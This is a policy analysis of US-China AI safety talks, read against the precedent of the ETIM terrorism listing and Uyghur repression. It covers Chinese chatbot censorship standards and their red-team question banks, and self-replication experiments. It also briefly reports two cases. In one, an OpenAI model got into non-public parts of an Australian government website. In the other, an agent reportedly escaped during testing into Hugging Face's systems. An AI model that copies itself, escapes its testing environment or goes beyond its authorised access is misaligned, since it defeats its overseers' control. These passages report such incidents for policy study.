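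Other countries have mostly gone on as before. Thailand returned its 40 Uyghur prisoners to China more than four years after the American order. Syria has taken Uyghur fighters into its army despite the UN listing. Intelligence Online's *Entre Pékin et Damas, un bras de fer feutré* (2026) reports that Beijing is quietly making investment conditional on limiting the rights of the roughly 20,000 Uyghurs in Syria. Most of them are not fighters, so the demand goes well beyond what the UN listing requires. The Syrian government has been deliberately vague in response.

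Washington's removal of ETIM from a single list is a seriously flawed test of whether the listing mattered. By then the camps had been running for more than three years and relations between the two governments were terrible, so an American gesture was unlikely to change anything. A listing can also help start a policy that later continues without it, so Roberts was consistent in predicting that the removal would have little effect while believing that the original listing had done great damage. The test counts against the idea that Beijing needed American approval to keep going, but it is much weaker evidence on whether Beijing needed approval in 2002.

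### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would be the Party's records from 2001 to 2003. They would support Roberts if they showed that leaders held back some measure in Xinjiang for fear of the American reaction and then went ahead after the listing. If leaders discussed ETIM only as a diplomatic matter, the view that the listing served as cover would look right. Records from 2016 and 2017 would show whether Chen proposed the camps or Xi ordered them, and whether anybody mentioned Syria. Drexel calls the causal power of the war on terror "unknowable", which is true only as long as these files stay closed. Leaks have already made Xi's 2014 speeches public.

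Some evidence could be gathered without a leak from Beijing. Annual figures for political arrests in Xinjiang from 1998 to 2005 would show whether arrests jumped after September 2001, after August 2002, or not at all. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's count of people detained abroad or returned to China combines the years before and after the listing, and could be broken down by year too. Nepal, Pakistan and the Central Asian states must have received written requests from China. If China began citing the UN listing in those requests after September 2002, and officials who had previously refused began to agree, the listing enabled at least that part of the repression.

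## What AI safety means in Chinese rules and in the talks with Washington

Washington and Beijing never agreed on a definition of terrorism, and in 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI safety, a term at least as vague. The Chinese for "AI safety" is *rengong zhineng anquan*, and *anquan* means both safety and security. The word appears in the Chinese for "seat belt" and in the name of the Ministry of State Security. A Chinese official who mentions AI *anquan* might mean a model that gives dangerous medical advice, a hacker who misuses one, a system that its developers can no longer stop, or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party.

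English usage also varies. Researchers tend to use "safety" for accidents and loss of control and "security" for attacks by people, but politicians do not always follow this distinction. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) observes that the second Trump administration avoided talk of "safety", and quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

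### A standard for chatbots

One of the most detailed official accounts of AI *anquan* is China's national standard for generative AI. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), released it in spring 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, examined it that summer.

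A company that wants to launch a chatbot for the Chinese public has to do the following:

1. Filter the data it trains the model on, and label data by standard methods.
2. Write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of content the service produces in every language it supports.
3. Update the bank at least once a month.
4. Put questions to the model and check that the answers are "safe", a process that engineers call red-teaming.
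5. File the model with the CAC and meet its standards before the launch.

The monthly updates suit political censorship because what the Party finds sensitive changes with the news. They would also help against users who keep finding new ways to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot.

The test questions must cover 31 "main safety and security risks". The list begins with violations of the Party's "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity and social stability", "promoting terrorism and extremism" and "endangering national security". The standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024, known as TC260-003, which already listed 31 risks. Eight came under core socialist values, nine were kinds of discrimination, five were commercial offences, seven were harms to other people's rights, including privacy, and two were inaccurate or unreliable answers. An American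 company would also want its chatbot to avoid most of these.

None of the 31 risks was loss of control. A general clause elsewhere in TC260-003 did tell companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help make malware or biological weapons. The document set no test for these dangers, but it did set pass marks for content. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% in another, which covered subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A company therefore could not pass by teaching its chatbot to avoid every mention of Xinjiang, and had to teach it an acceptable answer instead.

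### The sample questions

A body that played a key part in drafting the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which went on sale in 2024 as a supplement. According to the China Media Project's description, the political categories have a very broad meaning in these questions.

| Category of risk | What the sample questions place in it |
|---|---|
| Threats to state power | Advocating human rights |
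| Undermining national unity | Taiwan's democratisation; efforts to preserve Uyghur culture |
| Terrorism and extremism | Some academic research and public art |
| Endangering national security | Negative opinion of China abroad |

The Party official in Kashgar who called a poem "terrorism in the spiritual form" in 2003 would have readily accepted the third row of the table.

These questions are not part of the standard. Each company writes its own question bank, which might go further than the samples or less far, depending on how cautious the company is. Still, people who helped draft the rules presumably know how the CAC interprets them, so a company that needs the CAC's approval has good reason to follow their interpretation.

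### Asking three chatbots about Uyghur culture

Colville then asked three recent Chinese models, in English, "can you recommend any Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programs?" The models were Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek's R1-0528. Their makers had either helped draft the standard or signed a safety pledge with other Chinese companies the previous December.

Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended no programmes and replied with stock statements that the government was working hard to preserve the traditional culture of all ethnic groups, including Uyghurs. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes, but it also promoted government-sponsored ones and spoke of appreciating Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". In reply to a question about Taiwan from the sample set, Zhipu's model said that "there is no such thing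 as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan".

Colville reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside provider, so the evasive answer probably came from the model itself rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's website. In that case, foreigners who build products on the model would get the same answer unless they retrained it.

A few questions put to three models are more an illustration than a measurement, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. A stronger test would have asked each question many times and included other minorities for comparison. Still, the answers fit the pass marks in TC260-003 very well. The models talked about Uyghurs rather than refusing, and they gave the government's account of them.

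### Models that read Uyghur

A chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects is one form of censorship. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank partly funded by the Australian defence department, studied another form, in which the authorities use AI to watch and silence people. It published its findings in December 2025 with the Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group, and summarised them in *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, 2025).

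According to ASPI, AI now performs much of China's online censorship, and Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text. The state requires companies to remove forbidden material, which has created a market where other companies compete to build tools that find it faster and more cheaply.

ASPI also found that the Chinese government gives researchers money and incentives to develop large language models for minority languages, including Uyghur and Tibetan. ASPI says the explicit purpose is to monitor and control what people say online in those languages, both inside China and abroad. Language models in Uyghur could also serve translators, schools and hospitals.

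Uyghurs abroad have more to lose from this than most exiles. Beijing has pursued them through Interpol and foreign police for more than twenty years, but reading everything they write online takes many people who know the language. A good Uyghur-language model would remove that limit. Inside Xinjiang, the police platform that flagged people for investigation relied partly on crude signs such as heavy electricity use. A system that understood people's messages could be more accurate, but it would also find many more suspects, because the government treats a veil or a religious wedding as extremism.

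ASPI describes a similar use of AI across the criminal justice system. Police may identify a suspect with AI surveillance, a court may use AI to help draft the indictment and the sentence, and prison cameras may analyse the prisoner's face for emotions.

ASPI concludes that Beijing has adopted a definition of AI safety that puts regime security (the Party's hold on power) above human wellbeing. The national standard supports this conclusion, but only for chatbots. The surveillance findings don't show how Beijing defines AI safety, since a government can spy on people with AI without calling it "AI safety". ASPI also warns that companies in open societies could follow the same path if only the market restrains them.

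### Signs of real concern

Chinese institutions have nevertheless shown interest in the dangers that worry Western AI researchers most. At an AI safety summit in Britain in 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Chinese and Western scientists have also met unofficially in a series of International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, among them copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the pledge that companies made there.

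In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made a safety pledge of their own. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, the internet security firm Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of TikTok's developer, ByteDance. They promised to test their models during development, including by red-teaming, to ensure what the pledge's English version called "AI safety and security".

The government's own AI Safety Governance Framework goes further. Its first edition, in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second edition, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Unlike the CAC's filing rules, both editions are guidance that companies can ignore without penalty.

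Chinese laboratories have also run the tests that such warnings call for. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported an experiment in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two models the tools to act on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 made a separate working copy of itself in half the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90%. The experiment tested only whether the models could copy themselves when told to, not whether they would try without being asked.

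Seven months later Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a broader study of models from several countries. It covered seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation of people
- AI research without human control
- deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The researchers set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" as an intolerable level. No model crossed a red line, and most did not reach the yellow line for self-replication. That is more reassuring than the Fudan result, so the two teams must have drawn their lines in different places. Both results are old for this field. But nobody runs experiments like these to censor anything, and a researcher who wanted only to please the Propaganda Department would have no reason to report that a leading Chinese model could copy itself.

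### Are they worried about the same things?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, took the December 2024 pledge as evidence of "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on the need for safeguards against "catastrophic AI risks". He called it "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries. His colleague Matt Sheehan argues that the vague Chinese term for AI safety has begun to include international concerns, especially about AI's threat to human existence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said, "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

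The China Media Project thinks this "deserves caution". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the national standard, which was already in preparation when they signed. Two scientists who wrote a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan had also contributed to the standard. The project concludes that "AI safety and security" in the pledge probably means what it means in the standard, which is a Party-led effort that puts political security first.

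This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. China has only so many leading AI companies, and a regulator drafting a technical standard would naturally consult them. The same company can help write rules about forbidden content and also worry that its model might help somebody make a weapon. But the pledge was voluntary, and a company that breaks it loses little, whereas a company that ignores the standard cannot legally launch its product. A company without enough engineering time for both will usually put the standard first.

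The best support for Sheehan's claim of a change is a Communist Party decision of July 2024 that dealt with AI under several headings. The promise to improve how China develops and manages generative AI came in a passage on culture and online opinion. The promise to set up "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" came in the part on national security, close to passages on biosecurity and disaster relief. That suggests the leadership had started to see AI as a possible source of disasters, and AI safety as more than a matter of what chatbots say.

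Sheehan and the China Media Project can both be right. Sheehan describes a new meaning of *anquan*, and the China Media Project points out that the old meaning remains and still comes first. Clark's version is harder to defend. Some Chinese scientists and officials do care about the same risks as Anthropic, but the Chinese state also sees risk in many things that Anthropic would call free speech.

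For the same reason, the China Media Project says scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to discuss catastrophic risks, as long as they stay alert to the rest.

### Comparing 44 documents

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to measure the common ground more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 44 AI policy documents from the two countries: national laws and policies, company white papers, and the reports that companies publish with new models. They wanted to know what each side said at home, so they left out international declarations, which could be worded to please foreigners. This was sensible, since Xinjiang's leaders used to speak very differently to investors and to the Party.

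Researchers who could read both languages went through the documents line by line, tagging passages by the risk or method of regulation they discussed, with a scheme adapted from one at Georgetown University. They then rated the overlap between the two countries' positions on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Two of the researchers rated each subject separately and discussed their disagreements, but they did not calculate how often they had agreed.

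They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. Agreement was strong or moderate on making algorithms transparent, reliability, consulting many interested parties and using AI to improve safety. They concluded that the two countries had "concrete opportunities" to cooperate.

One of the documents behind the strong rating on transparency was TC260-003, which asks companies to disclose certain information about their models. The same document's list of 31 risks began with core socialist values. A subject-by-subject comparison will find agreement wherever two governments have written about the same subject, but it is less able to show what each government puts first. Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for promising topics for talks, so they had good reason to focus on the overlap. They also cite Giardini and Fritz, who found that the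 two countries' content rules diverged because their political priorities did.

The study is also dated. The main American policy it covered was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The overlap in 2024 was partly between Beijing and an administration that has since left office.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but the current AI talks began with a trade negotiation in September.

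Economic officials from both countries met in New York on 20 September and discussed a way to contact each other about AI, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva, so this was the first only within the trade talks.

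Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published their agreements at the end of it. The seventh of the eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) provided for a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to AI", with another exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The White House text was almost identical except for the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, so the American text has a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Yet the Chinese text uses "AI"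 throughout, as Xi still did in November. The difference is small, but it means the two governments did not fully agree even on what to call the subject of their talks. Many AI researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, and anyone who read the American text that way would think it covered much less than the Chinese one.

Analysts mostly welcomed the modest result. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). He was also referring to a promised agreement on crisis communication between the two armed forces.

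### Bessent's agenda

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue when he spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

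On this agenda, the meaning of *anquan* matters most for testing. An American tester might want to know whether a model can plan a cyberattack or deceive the people who supervise it. Shanghai AI Laboratory could discuss that in detail. But for the CAC, testing a model before release mainly means the 2,000 questions. So what the Americans learned would depend a great deal on which Chinese officials came. The public accounts mention trade officials but not the CAC.

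Bessent was describing what Washington expected, and Beijing's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human control as subjects. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed this out a week after his speech and added that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what kind of incident would require an alert, or how either side should respond to one.

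A case from that summer shows why the missing threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models had got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The company reported no sign that the model had reached patients' records. The American model had acted outside its limits, but the incident harmed nobody and had nothing to do with China. Officials might disagree over whether this was the kind of early warning the channel was for or none of Beijing's business. Chinese rules complicate the question further because they count forbidden political content as a safety risk.

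In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He argued that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

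### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against security risks of artificial intelligence" and keep it under human control. Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) carried this official Chinese account in English. The Chinese word translated as "security" was almost certainly *anquan*, which could equally have been translated as "safety". In the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.

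EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the official account describes no safety measure that the leaders agreed on. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he accepted that the technology had harmful sides that needed careful management. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Xi, by contrast, called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. A common standard therefore looks unlikely while Trump is president.

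Bessent reported a more definite result the day after the meeting, telling the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. AsiaOne published his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

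These are two different promises. If humans must take part in any military decision, a ship's missile defence could not fire by itself, even though it may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. If the rule covers only major operations, armies could automate almost every decision below the order to attack. Bessent used both versions in one interview, so the leaders may have agreed on a principle without discussing where it applied. The Chinese account mentions Xi's general wish for human control but not military decisions. Beijing might still accept the rule, since it accepted a narrower one for nuclear weapons in 2024. So far, though, the rule is known only from the American account of the conversation. The Chinese government has not confirmed it, and neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance.

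The two countries kept competing over AI during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He saw no conflict between staying ahead and the military agreement. Exchanging test methods may be harder to reconcile with this rivalry, because a government that regards the other side's models as weapons will be careful about explaining how it finds weaknesses in its own.

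Under the September agreement, the two governments were to hold an AI exchange in November. By early December neither seemed to have announced one separate from the Shenzhen meeting, or the opening of the incident channel. They may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

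## Whether shared AI safety frameworks could be bent in the same way

Analysts disagree about how far Washington should take its AI dialogue with Beijing, largely because they disagree about whether Beijing would misuse any agreement. Nobody in this debate seems to have compared the dialogue with the listing of ETIM. Kyle Chan comes closest in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, but he treats past counterterrorism cooperation as an encouraging precedent. Critics have therefore not yet pointed out the faults in the comparison made here.

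### The case for refusing

In *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic call hopes of working with the Communist Party on AI "a fool's errand". Both are fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China.

They base their argument on Beijing's record. In 2006 China signed an agreement that put an American reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, at the centre of its nuclear programme. Over the next decade, they write, bodies tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical and design data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Beijing voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, but in 2022 the G7 and the EU were still asking it to stop helping banned petroleum products enter the country. They also argue that Covid came from a Chinese laboratory with American funding,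 a claim that remains disputed. Their complaint that Beijing withheld information early in the pandemic is better supported.

They predict that Beijing will offer cooperation on AI safety in return for looser limits on American technology. They expect it to then help write agreements that hold back American companies, break those agreements, and ask for more concessions before it complies.

There is some support for the first part of this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggested that the new dialogue would go better if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Xiao is deputy director of a security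 centre at Tsinghua University, and the request is a mild version of the trade that de la Bruyère and Picarsic warned about. Washington has not agreed to it so far, and it tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit.

Most of their precedents are about theft and broken promises. Counterterrorism is a better precedent for the fear that Beijing would turn a shared idea against its own people. Beijing began relabelling old unrest as terrorism within months of 9/11 and faced no consequences for ignoring Bush's warnings. But China also scanned containers for the United States in the same years, and nobody has shown that this helped the police in Xinjiang. The record therefore supports refusing some kinds of cooperation more than refusing all of them.

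### Talking without Beijing's definitions

Alex Colville of the China Media Project writes that international cooperation on AI "is a must" but needs a clear view of what Beijing wants. He was answering an article in the journal *Nature* that urged other governments to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and has since launched in Shanghai. He wants China to take part in such cooperation but doubts that it should lead. He quotes an official commentary that describes China's own AI safety framework as a way to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad.

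The Australian think tank ASPI takes a similar view. Its full study, *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), explains that Beijing has made AI safety part of its "Comprehensive National Security Concept", a doctrine that treats political, economic, technological and social risks as a single security problem. A government that accepted the Chinese term could unknowingly accept the doctrine too. In its newsletter *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026), the Human Rights Foundation, the campaign group that paid for the study, recommends "clear-eyed caution" about any American cooperation with China on AI.

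The history of ETIM supports an argument these critics have not made, that a shared definition can outlast the cooperation that produced it. Washington took ETIM off one of its lists in 2020, but Beijing kept citing the UN entry Washington had helped create. If a joint statement condemned "threats to AI security" without defining them, a later American president could disown it, but Beijing could still quote it.

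However, keeping out Beijing's definitions requires writing better ones, not just declining to adopt them. Washington never accepted the Chinese meaning of "AI incidents", but the September agreement it signed uses the term without defining it, so each government can interpret the phrase as it likes.

### The case for narrow cooperation

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four risks of working with a rival on safety research. Cooperation might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

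They judged that verification and writing common protocols, including standards for reporting incidents, carried less of this risk than joint testing or shared infrastructure. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. They compared it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

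RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites a different Cold War precedent. In the 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. An unsafe Chinese AI system might hurt Americans too. RAND still thinks it safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical matters. Its view is closer to Bucknall's than it appears, because Bucknall's team counts such protocols as technical cooperation.

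The Brookings collection came out of an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University. One of its Chinese contributors, Qi Haotian, argues that the two countries can act against specific dangers, such as AI-enabled break-ins at hospitals and banks, without agreeing on political values. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, go further and say that each side should use the dialogue to describe its own methods, without negotiating or giving anything up in return.

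These are good reasons to talk. But all four dangers on Bucknall's list are to the cooperating government, and the list omits the danger that the other government might use the cooperation against people it rules. The American listing of ETIM would have passed Bucknall's test easily, because it gave China no technology, revealed no secrets and created no backdoor. However, Bucknall and colleagues set out to study technical factors, and they do warn that political interests could take over the writing of protocols.

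Each part of a possible framework therefore needs a second test of what Beijing would gain from it that it lacks now, and who would decide what the shared word covers.

### Incident warnings

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The warnings Xiao has in mind would mostly concern machines: unexpected behaviour by advanced models, AI failures in critical infrastructure, major cyber events and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

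Xiao gives the example of an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source Chinese model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reportedly helped contain it. A warning about such an event would name a company and a model, and it is hard to see how Beijing could use that against Uyghurs.

Beijing and Washington would each learn of the other's failures sooner. Until they agree on what an incident is, whoever sends the warning decides what counts as one. Bucknall and colleagues think a common standard would have to specify what kind and size of event requires a report, what the report should contain and who should receive it.

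With shared AI safety frameworks, the risk that one side won't respond is probably bigger than the risk of abuse. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### Test methods

RAND points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality. But Chinese companies do not need American help to make a chatbot avoid a subject, since they already train models well enough to satisfy the censors. Sharing test methods would carry a greater military risk, since a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack can also help someone train a model to carry one out.

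Beijing lacks foreign trust in its models. If a Chinese company could advertise that its chatbot had passed tests agreed with Washington, buyers abroad might take this as approval of the whole product, including what it says about Xinjiang. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, the political controls in a Chinese model can survive when a foreign developer adapts it. Some firms tried to remove pro-Party bias from a DeepSeek model and failed, and others did not try. The two governments could avoid implying such approval by exchanging methods without certifying each other's models.

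### Jointly defined risks

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and published three reports on AI terminology. Unofficial glossaries are useful because they can show where two sides mean different things by the same word, whereas a joint statement by two presidents is usually meant to show agreement.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that terms such as "secure and controllable", which Xi used at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, can mean protecting users or protecting the state. Precise wording doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2015 Xi promised that China would not knowingly support the theft of trade secrets with the intent of helping its companies compete. Neither government trusted the other to judge "intent", and the agreement soon failed. The Shanghai treaty on the "three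 evil forces" defined them fairly narrowly but let each member use wider definitions at home.

Definitions work best when they describe something an outsider can check. Two governments can agree that a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, even if they would disagree about whether it had threatened "stability". Beijing would gain foreign endorsement from an agreement that relied on abstract terms like "stability", but would gain little from one that listed specific acts.

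International standards can also serve as a pretext. Bucknall and colleagues describe a world trade rule that requires countries to use international standards instead of their own. They say Chinese bodies largely pushed through some international telecommunications standards themselves, and the rule then helped those bodies impose the standards on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues consider this sort of misuse the exception.

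### Harmful content

Xiao also proposes "coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes". Beijing can already delete content at home, but it cannot delete a video that an exile posts on an American platform. Joint rules could give it an agreed category under which to request removal. China also called the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang "disinformation". American companies might refuse such requests, but companies in countries that depend on Chinese money might comply.

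Compatible watermarks, another of Xiao's proposals, are less dangerous. These marks let a computer recognise that AI made a picture or recording, and both countries have already introduced rules on them. A mark that recorded only that AI made the picture would give Beijing nothing to use against anyone, but if it also identified the user, police could trace the person who made a film about the camps.

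Kimmel concludes that the two sides "will never agree" on censorship and advises Washington to respond with its own countermeasures. That seems right, and it is a good reason to leave content rules out of the dialogue.

### "Non-state actors"

The two governments seem readiest to agree on the need to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals. AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* quotes Bessent as saying in May 2026 that the talks would aim to stop powerful models spreading to "non-state actors". Xiao calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

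Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues. They rated twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for how feasible progress was and how much it mattered. Risks from non-state actors ranked among the highest on the two scores combined, along with nuclear risk, biosecurity controls, and chemical and similar weapons. The former officials were much more pessimistic, and put only nuclear risk and using AI to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software above 50% for feasibility. The sample of 13 is tiny and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, but the results fit what officials have said.

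Unfortunately, this is also the subject most like the terrorism of 2001. A non-state actor is anyone who is not a government, so the term covers an al-Qaeda cell, a gang of fraudsters and the World Uyghur Congress. How an agreement against malicious non-state actors is used depends on who decides which of them are malicious. The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference, as Xiao reports it, called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by "terrorist organizations, extremist groups, and transnational criminal networks". Authorities in Xinjiang can treat even a veil as a sign of extremism. The list also leaves out governments, so it does not cover a state that uses AI to watch a whole people.

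Chan proposes that the two countries share information about attempts to misuse AI, including sample prompts, patterns of behaviour and "the possible individuals or groups involved". Another contributor to the Brookings collection, Zheng Lefeng, wants both countries to align AI governance with the UN's counterterrorism agenda. ETIM is already on the UN's terrorism list, and each government decides for itself who belongs to ETIM.

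From this, Beijing could gain much the same thing as in 2002, another government's agreement on a label. It might also gain something new, access to American companies' records of what exiles ask their chatbots, which would interest the Chinese police a great deal.

AI misuse is still a real danger. Kimmel mentions violent extremists who have used AI to plan attacks, and a person who designs a virus threatens Chinese and Americans alike. It would be foolish to drop the whole subject because one part of it is open to abuse. A rule banning certain uses of a model for everyone would cover designing a virus without anyone having to decide who is an extremist.

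### Monitoring tools

Beijing has not finished building AI that can monitor what people say in Uyghur and other minority languages. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models and most other commercial ones do this badly, because small languages bring in little profit.

In this case, safety research could supply technology that Beijing lacks. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may grant it in a language its makers tested less. Researchers from both countries might reasonably want to collect examples of dangerous requests in Uyghur and build a filter that recognises them. The authorities could then retrain the filter to recognise prayers or complaints about the police, and whoever ran it would decide what counted as harmful.

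Representative Sander Levin's worry about surveillance equipment before the Beijing Olympics applies well to software of this kind.

Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for censors' jobs and found that companies in China also still rely on people for cultural and political judgement. Better shared tools for classifying text could reduce that reliance. General testing software matters less, because some of it, such as the British government's Inspect, is already free for anyone to use.

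### A warning that names a Uyghur group

In a hypothetical case, Beijing uses the incident channel in 2027 to accuse a Uyghur group of misusing AI. Each step has some basis in the earlier record or in what officials have said about the channel.

1. China tells Washington that members of a Uyghur group in Turkey used a Chinese model to write code for an attack on a power company in Urumqi. The model is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download it and run it. As EconoTimes reported Bessent's plan, each side should be able to send warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, so this one would qualify.
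2. An American official receives the message. If the official works for the Treasury, whose secretary has been the main American voice on the dialogue, he or she may know little about either Uyghurs or malicious code. A warning marked urgent also invites a quick reply, whereas the two governments discussed listing ETIM for months.
3. American specialists check the claim. They can examine the code and ask for evidence of a break-in. But a developer cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, so the group's name must have come from somewhere else. It might have come from a spy, a seized phone or a prisoner under interrogation.
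4. Washington responds. It could warn power companies about the code and leave out the name. Or it could give the name to the FBI and to American AI companies, which might search the group's accounts, and then tell Beijing what they had found.
5. An American bulletin reports that a Uyghur group "reportedly" used AI to plan an attack. A second agency copies the sentence without mentioning China. The judges in Huzaifa Parhat's case suspected that claims about ETIM had travelled in this way.
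6. Beijing asks Turkey to deport the group's members and presents the American bulletin as independent confirmation.

The message does little harm until step 4, when Washington repeats the name or sends information back. An American official might well refuse to do either. Washington turned down every other Uyghur group that China wanted it to list, and it trusts Beijing less now than it did in 2002. But those refusals came from specialists with time to read the files. A president who wanted a trade agreement might see repeating the name as a small concession. The ETIM announcement similarly suited the preparations for Jiang's visit to Texas.

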